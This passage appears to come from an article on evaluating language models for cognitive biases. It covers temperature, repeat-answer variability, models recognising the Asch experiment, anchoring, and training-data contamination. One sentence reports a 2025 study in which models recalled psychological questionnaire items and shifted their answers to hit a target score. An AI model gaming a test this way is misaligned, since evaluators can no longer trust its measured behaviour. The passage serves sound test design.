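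Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, affects both the spread and the size of the measured effect. Suppose a model prices the T-shirt at $45 with 90% probability and at $60 with 10%, and the blazer changes these probabilities to 60% and 40%. At temperature zero, the model picks the more likely price, so it answers $45 with and without the blazer, which hides a 10% rise in its average price. If the probabilities instead go from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the answer jumps from $45 to $60, although the average hardly changes. The test should use the same temperature as the product it assesses.

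A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Morla and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B score job candidates twice at each of several temperatures. It gave the same score both times in 98% of cases at temperature zero, 64% at 0.4 and 27% at 1. Since repeated answers at zero are nearly always the same, testing more items is more useful than repeating the same ones.

Models may also recognise famous experiments. Bose adapted the Asch conformity study, in which several people give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46.2% of trials. With invented symbols instead of lines, it did so in only 3.8%, which suggests that it was mostly recalling the textbook result. With no personality in the prompt, the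 larger gpt-oss-120b followed the group in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and never when it didn't. A prompt for the jewellery test should therefore not mention halo effects or bias.

A model can show no context effect because it already knows the answer, just as it can show one because it recognises the experiment. In Bose's anchoring test, gpt-oss-120b had an anchoring index of 0 on general-knowledge questions and about 0.95 on invented quantities. The high figure isn't necessarily evidence of bias, since the anchor was the only information available. But a benchmark containing only well-known facts would have suggested that the model never anchors. Valuing a second-hand necklace probably falls between these extremes, because a model knows something about jewellery but not the price of that piece.

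Training data can include test images as well as text. *GenPT* (2026) found strong evidence that multimodal models had been trained on the images used in classic projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous pictures. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that models could recall questions from widely used psychological questionnaires and adjust their answers to reach a target score. Few studies guard against this prior exposure. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports a review of 53 studies, only one of which had compared models with people on new scenarios.

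One remedy is to generate many new versions of a test from a template. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* used 200 management scenarios to generate 30,000 tests, with paired prompts that differed only in the element meant to cause the bias. For valuation, the equivalent is to photograph new items. Lee has released the necklace photographs, so later models may have been trained on them along with the receipt price. Morla and colleagues keep part of their test set private and publish a digital fingerprint of each item, so outsiders can check that nobody has changed the set since.
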